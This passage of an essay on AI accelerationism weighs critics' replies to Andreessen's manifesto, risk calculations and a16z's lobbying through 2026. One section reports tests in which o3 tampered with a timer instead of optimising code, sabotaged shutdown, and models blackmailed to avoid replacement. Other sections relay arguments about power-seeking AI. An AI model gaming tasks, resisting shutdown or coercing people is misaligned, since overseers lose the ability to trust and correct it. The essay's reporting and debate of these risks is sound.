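The people worried about AI who have replied to Andreessen are mostly friendly to technology, and several share his view of nuclear reactors. Before the manifesto came out, the journalist Matthew Yglesias had spent part of 2023 drafting and abandoning an article on what he calls the techno-optimist's fallacy, because he doubted that anyone believed it. The fallacy is to infer that each new technology is good from the true premise that technology has done enormous good overall. Yglesias's counterexample is the improvement in fentanyl manufacturing. He agrees with Andreessen that activists in the 1970s got reactors regulated until they were unprofitable, a stronger claim than the cost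 evidence supports, but he doesn't think it follows that the best amount of regulation is zero.

Andreessen could answer that he never called every invention good, and that he objects to letting activists and officials pick the exceptions. That position is easier to defend, but it is a claim about how well regulators choose, and nuclear power is only one example of their choices.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Andreessen's June 2023 essay in "The Dial of Progress". He suspects that Andreessen and others think of society as having a single dial for progress, which frightened people keep turning down, so that any concession on AI will also slow progress in housing, medicine and energy. Mowshowitz wants faster progress in almost every other field, but he thinks AI has to be judged separately because he expects it to kill everyone if developers get it wrong.

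In a March 2023 essay, seven months before the manifesto, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI should be an exception to the general case for pressing ahead with new technology. He grants that the opponents of nuclear power did great harm. His argument uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. If a coin lands heads three times in four and pays even money, a gambler who stakes everything on heads ten times running ends up with almost 58 times the starting money on average, but goes broke 94% of the time. Under the Kelly criterion, the right stake is half the gambler's money each time. Alexander thinks most technologies are good bets with a limited stake, which civilisation should keep making, but that building one that could end the world means staking everything.

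Even the worst reactor accidents do limited harm, and people can learn from them, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a group led by UN agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Others put the toll much higher, but it was still limited, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of that type. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to share lessons.

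An accelerationist can object that AI research also proceeds through many small experiments, with plenty of failures to learn from, and that many opponents of nuclear power were just as sure that nuclear power was the special case. Both points are fair, so the argument for treating AI as an exception has to rest on something about AI itself.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Andreessen about almost all of history, and complained that a malaria vaccine spent 23 years in trials, six of them because of the World Health Organization's "precautions". He worried that technology enlarges wars, makes exploitation easier and gives more power to the reckless. He said these dangers wouldn't be enough to make him give up techno-optimism, but AI agents would. As AI systems take on longer tasks, he argued, they have to make more judgments about which outcomes to favour, and nobody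 understands well how training shapes those judgments. An agent much more capable than its supervisors could appear to serve them while gathering power. Ngo thought a good outcome was more likely than this, but he wanted a "techno-humanism" that would put as much effort into understanding minds and values as into building machines, because people have no "reset button" if they lose control.

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, concedes even more to Andreessen, writing that the costs of even a decade's delay to technology are "incredibly high". But he sees AI as a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He argues that having more resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, and that humans are in the way of both. He admits that this story is speculative and has several steps. Still, it requires only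 an AI that pursues goals competently, whereas the claim Andreessen mocked in June requires a survival instinct left over from evolution.

Buterin also rejects the idea that the techno-capital machine will fix its own mistakes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to make it recover. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and his examples include:

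- cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and faster vaccines;
- secure hardware, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are;
- satellite internet and local supplies that keep working when supply chains fail;
- fact-checking systems that favour notes with support from across the political spectrum.

Most of what Buterin proposes would be worth having even if fears about AI came to nothing, which is its main attraction. His proposals are weaker on superintelligence, the problem that sets AI apart. He concedes that better vaccines and safer computers don't deal with it, and his preferred answer is for humans to merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces. That offers no obvious protection if superintelligence arrives before the interfaces do.

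### The "murder" claim as a sum

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI amounts to murder is about numbers of deaths, so it can be expressed as a calculation. Let *D* be the lives lost through a year's delay, *N* the lives that extinction would end, and *r* the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of extinction. The delay saves lives on balance if *r* × *N* is greater than *D*. If a year's delay loses 6 million lives and 8 billion people are alive, it breaks even when it cuts the probability of extinction by 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

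| Lives lost per year of delay | Lives at stake | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 8 billion | 0.0075 points |
| 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 points |
| 62 million | 8 billion | 0.78 points |
| 6 million | 80 billion, counting some future people | 0.0075 points |

The third row assumes that AI would immediately end death from every cause, preventing about 170,000 deaths a day. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold. If each person saved by AI gained ten more years, while the average person alive has forty left, the 0.075 points would fall to about 0.02.

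This calculation turns Andreessen's murder charge against his own position. If causing preventable deaths by delay is murder, then so is refusing a delay that would have saved more people. His charge holds only if delay would reduce the risk by close to zero, and he doesn't argue for that in the manifesto.

His examples also make delay look more harmful than it needs to be. Self-driving cars could prevent many crashes without superintelligence, so a pause on the most powerful systems wouldn't have to delay them. Their delays also sometimes have causes other than excessive caution. Karpf, in *A reply to Noah Smith tech optimism*, recalls that a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and drove on for another 20 feet, and he says the company then lied to regulators.

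Three premises of the calculation are in dispute, beginning with whether the risk is real. Andreessen argues that it isn't, because machines work for us and have no wants. Tests in 2025 made it hard to believe that machines always work for us. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model tampered with the timer instead. Palisade Research gave o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Anthropic put models from several developers in a fictional company, where many resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

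The settings were contrived, especially the blackmail one, and the rates apply to models from 2025. None of the models needed a will to live in Andreessen's sense, since trying to finish the task could explain the sabotage. This isn't reassuring, because Buterin describes roughly the same mechanism. The results are evidence against the toaster comparison, though they don't establish a probability of extinction.

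Delay lowers the risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Opponents of a pause reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest models and would have only older ones to test during a pause. They also fear a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

The third dispute is over whether others would race ahead. Alexander thinks safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead over China. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports his estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would cost at most 1–2% of training costs. That is a good answer to people who say any rule would lose the race, but it doesn't cover a year's halt, which would shorten the American lead by a year unless China halted too.

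### Bostrom's surgery

The best recent case for haste comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In its simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

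The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%, which is still a far higher risk than most people would accept from a power station. The choice is also artificial, because the only options are launching now and never launching.

Bostrom then adds to his model the option of waiting while safety improves. Very fast progress in safety favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delay is longest when progress falls between these extremes, but it is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to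 berth". The manifesto, by contrast, treats any deceleration as causing deaths and never preventing them.

The model counts only the interests of people already alive. Earlier formal work, which Bostrom surveys, mostly took future generations into account, and his own 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In a note heading the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would have to be weighed before judging which timeline is best. He also appears to have written a reply under the LessWrong version saying that he would not argue that the model's stance is the correct one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, is unpersuaded. He is 58, so the model counts his life, but he finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that AI will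 kill him before he turns 65.

### What accelerationists can say back

If extinction is bad enough, a tiny probability of it can justify banning almost anything. This objection is very strong against Taleb's infinities and against arguments that count trillions of future people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that policymakers should be deeply reluctant to impose massive, concrete losses on people alive today for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. But the break-even calculation counts only the present population, and its threshold of 0.075 percentage points is about one chance in 1,300, which is not a fantastically small number. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure a change that small when informed estimates of the total risk differ by orders of magnitude, so neither supporters of delay nor Andreessen can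 show whether a pause would reduce the risk by enough.

The other rejoinder is that the power needed to enforce a ban could be misused. Stopping every company and government from building something so profitable would take strong international enforcement. In the 2024 podcast interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin tells the host, Rob Wiblin, that many people would try to take control of the enforcement system for ends they already had. He says it might start by restricting superintelligence and move on to human genetic enhancement, which he favours. Restrictions do tend to last. The German government's nuclear moratorium of March 2011 was supposed to run for three months, but it became part of a permanent phase-out.

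Leaving AI to a few approved developers might concentrate power even more. In nine online polls, Buterin asked people to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a ten-year monopoly for one company, government or international body, and a majority preferred the delay every time. The samples were small and hardly representative, but the answers suggest that some of the distrust Andreessen directs at regulators would apply to the AI companies too.

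A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the risk of one counts when weighing a pause. If a year's pause cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and raised the risk of permanent tyranny by as much, it would have achieved very little to justify the lives lost to the delay.

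## How the argument has been used in disputes over AI policy since 2023

Andreessen's case against caution soon moved into politics, first through labels that technologists used in a dispute among themselves and later through the lobbying and election spending of his firm, a16z. The firm's money and contacts are easy to trace, but the argument about precaution is harder to trace. a16z's policy staff have used it, including the nuclear example, while the politicians who sided with the firm talked mostly about start-ups, China and conflicting state laws.

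### Decels and doomers

Effective accelerationists call anyone who wants slower AI development a "decel", short for decelerationist. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. People on Twitter used both words loosely, so someone who wanted safety tests could get the same label as someone who wanted a worldwide halt.

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to effective altruism, and Emmett Shear, who briefly took over, had said that AI development should slow down. Many commentators read the dismissal as a coup by doomers and Altman's return within five days as a win for accelerationists.

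There is little evidence for that reading. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that he was removed because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, among other things. Her complaint involved safety, but it was about his honesty with the board rather than the speed of development.

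Some critics reject both camps. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that accelerationists and people who fear extinction belong to one family of ideologies, and that both distract from harms AI is already causing. A shared origin may explain why the two sides argue in such similar terms, but it doesn't show that either is wrong about the risk.

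*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for similarities between the manifesto, DAIR's research philosophy, and "The Problem", in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. It examines what future each text describes, how it treats different social groups, what role it gives technology in history, and how much control it leaves to people. It finds that all three present the future as largely fixed unless readers accept a single remedy: a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and grassroots resistance for DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the options governments consider, and they prefer rules that change as evidence comes in.

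The charge of determinism doesn't fit Andreessen well. He is confident about markets, but he also thinks bad ideas stopped nuclear power, so he can't believe that technological progress is inevitable. MIRI's forecast is conditional too, since its researchers think a halt would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev's study is a close reading of one text for each camp, not a survey of opinion. They see similar assumptions in government policy, including President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, but they say it is unclear how those assumptions entered policy.

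O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, criticise accelerationism from the perspective of post-growth economics, which includes the de-growth that Andreessen lists as an enemy. They take extinction seriously, and object less to accelerationists' faith in technology than to their "blind faith in markets" to guide it. They argue that an AI developed in an economy bent on endless growth may learn to pursue growth too, and that "the opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself". This is a reply to the manifesto's first premise, that growth is the source of everything good. The argument is weakest in explaining how an economy's goals would get into an AI system, because developers choose training objectives and gross domestic product isn't one of them.

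### Little Tech and the Trump endorsement

The manifesto's vocabulary entered campaign finance within two months. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z with Andreessen, announced that the firm would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees by the following July. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman. The first large sums given under the techno-optimist label therefore had little to do with AI.

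In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups and argued that large companies use regulation to lock out challengers. This repeats the bootlegger argument from Andreessen's June 2023 essay but includes hardly any of the argument about precaution. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to back politicians who support start-ups and oppose those who don't, whatever their party.

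Later that month both men endorsed Trump. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that they feared the Biden administration would crush "Little Tech". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes at length from the podcast in which they explained their endorsement. They had dined with Trump and discussed his party's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to fearing that somebody would build an uncontrollable 500-mile-an-hour car, "so we're going to just outlaw cars now".

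That is an attack on precaution, though it doesn't use the word, but the comparison is unfair because Biden's order outlawed nothing. Its main requirement for developers was to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so at a rally in December 2023, months before the dinner, so the podcast is good evidence that the founders had access to him, but not that they gave him the idea.

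Their influence on appointments is clearer. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to become a senior White House adviser on AI, and by June 2026 Andreessen was advising Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes.

### California's SB 1047

a16z's best-known fight over AI safety was against SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down models under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI also opposed the bill, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

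A year later, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, criticized the bill as precautionary. In *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), he accuses its supporters of banning open-source AI, demanding virtually impossible audits, and imposing "expansive liability". The first charge is wrong, since the bill did not ban open models. The liability charge is stronger, because a company that publishes a model can't control what strangers do with it, and its lawyers might well advise against publishing.

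In place of precaution, McCune wants innovation to be legal unless someone clearly shows it to be dangerous, and he wants regulators to have to justify a rule before founders have to justify a product. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong version of the precautionary principle, though McCune never defines the precaution in his title. He also blames "outdated regulations" for making new nuclear plants nearly impossible to build.

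California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. a16z had wanted the bill to fail, but Newsom rejected its reasoning. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

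### The nuclear comparison

The nuclear example appears most plainly in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 podcast with McCune and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy. McCune says nuclear policy has given the United States "two, three" new plants in fifty years. He thinks this was an unintended effect of setting up the regulator, and that treating AI similarly would mean losing medical breakthroughs and then losing to China. His figure is far too low, since the number of working American reactors doubled between 1974 and 1990.

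a16z was partly answering a comparison that others had made first. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency doesn't license power stations. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. The slow construction of American reactors is therefore relevant to Altman's licensing idea, but it says little about international inspections.

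Perault's alternative is to "regulate use, do not regulate development". He argues that the authorities should prosecute people who use AI to defraud or discriminate, mostly under existing laws. He likens acting earlier to restraining a person because a computer predicts a crime. The comparison works for ordinary misuse, but governments already inspect aircraft designs and drug trials before anyone gets hurt, and few people object. Perault concedes that existing law is "probably not where we end". His interviewer, Erik Torenberg, had suggested that AI seemed very far from giving serious help to terrorists or cybercriminals.

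### Paris and the state laws

Vice President JD Vance gave the accelerationist side its most prominent speech at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument. Vance credited nobody for it and didn't mention the precautionary principle or the history of nuclear reactors. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

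Andreessen had invested in Vance's venture capital fund, and in March 2025 Vance spoke at an a16z conference, where he said he belonged to both the "techno-optimists" and the populists. But many conservatives distrusted regulation long before 2023, and Vance could easily have given the same Paris speech without the manifesto.

The campaign against state AI laws has had mixed results. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. While he was still considering the order, Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* complained that accelerationists controlled Washington's AI policy.

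Supporters of overriding state AI laws mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups and help China. Perault wants the federal government to regulate AI development and states to punish harmful conduct. He cites Colorado's law as a bad example because it requires companies to determine whether their AI is "high risk" and, if so, assess its likely effects. He prefers a proposal that would simply have banned using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law. That would cost a small company much less, but an assessment might catch bias that a rejected job applicant may never discover.

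McCune's historical example is aviation. He says inconsistent state and federal rules held back American airlines until Congress centralised regulation in 1938, and that the delay in "coherent oversight" slowed improvements in safety. This example supports a single set of national rules much better than it supports having no rules. Rubenstein was still arguing in *The Myth of Inevitability* (November 2026) that states have an opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

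### Election money, and whose interests it served

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began work in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its April 2026 filings show $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, which brought its funds to over $51 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Common Dreams puts total spending by the firm and its founders on the 2026 midterms at $115 million. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, counts another $6.24 million in lobbying by a16z from 2023 to 2025.

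One of the super PAC's main targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and then ran for Congress. Voters heard little about precaution. Instead, an affiliate of Leading the Future ran an advertisement in January 2026 claiming that Bores had made his money developing technology for the immigration authorities, which he says is false. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, John O'Farrell, a former a16z partner, interpreted the tactic as a warning to other legislators: "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He also objected to spending by the other side, where Public First Action, which has support from Anthropic executives, had spent more than $3 million to help Bores.

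McCune defends a16z by arguing that it is catching up. He says effective altruists spent ten years and far more money persuading think tanks and legislators to fear AI. Philanthropists did fund a great deal of that work, but grants for research and advocacy aren't the same as advertisements against a candidate.

The best argument for a16z's campaign concerns competition. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault argues that compliance costs burden some companies more than others. A legal team that costs $2 million a year (an illustrative figure) is a negligible expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Perault also says that a16z's funds run for ten years, so the firm would lose money if AI products harmed people and the public turned against them.

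Critics reply that the firm's interests are wider than its slogan suggests. Techdirt's Mike Masnick points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, a large company. a16z has also invested in OpenAI. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have exempted any five-person startup. Perault's point about ten-year funds is reasonable for scams and faulty products, but weaker for disasters, because investors can lose only their stake while strangers bear the rest of the damage.

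The competition argument may still be true. Masnick, who thinks a16z wanted access to power all along, agrees with the firm on open models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes a letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 against federal limits on models anyone can download. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its release, but Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign.

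### The turn of 2026

The Trump administration became much more cautious in the summer of 2026, about nine months after Torenberg's "very far away" remark. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an earlier draft order was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release.

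The government then went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On 26 June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials also wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The voluntary 30-day review fits the weak version of the precautionary principle, while approving individual customers is closer to the strong one. But Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

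Andreessen kept to his old position. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation recorded on 25 June, he named regulation, policy choices and infrastructure among the biggest barriers to progress. Coinlive describes a satirical post in which he suggested that today's AI regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, which is similar to his claim about fire. His account of nuclear power has sometimes been looser than the one about the Greens. In an undated episode of The a16z Show, he says, "We decided we didn't want nuclear power, right?" That version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who invented the precautionary principle. But he hasn't withdrawn his account about the Greens, and a16z added no correction when it reissued the manifesto podcast.

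Other opponents of regulation changed their positions more. In September David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, developers can release what they like but must pay for the damage. Liability can't compensate anyone for an extinction, however, and McCune had also objected to "expansive liability" in SB 1047.

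On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says officials were considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

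The accord shares Andreessen's optimism, but its controls and audits are forms of risk management, which is on his list of enemies. A handful of large companies negotiated its terms, and future start-ups had no representation. Perault had found the same defect in the voluntary commitments companies made to Biden's White House in 2023.
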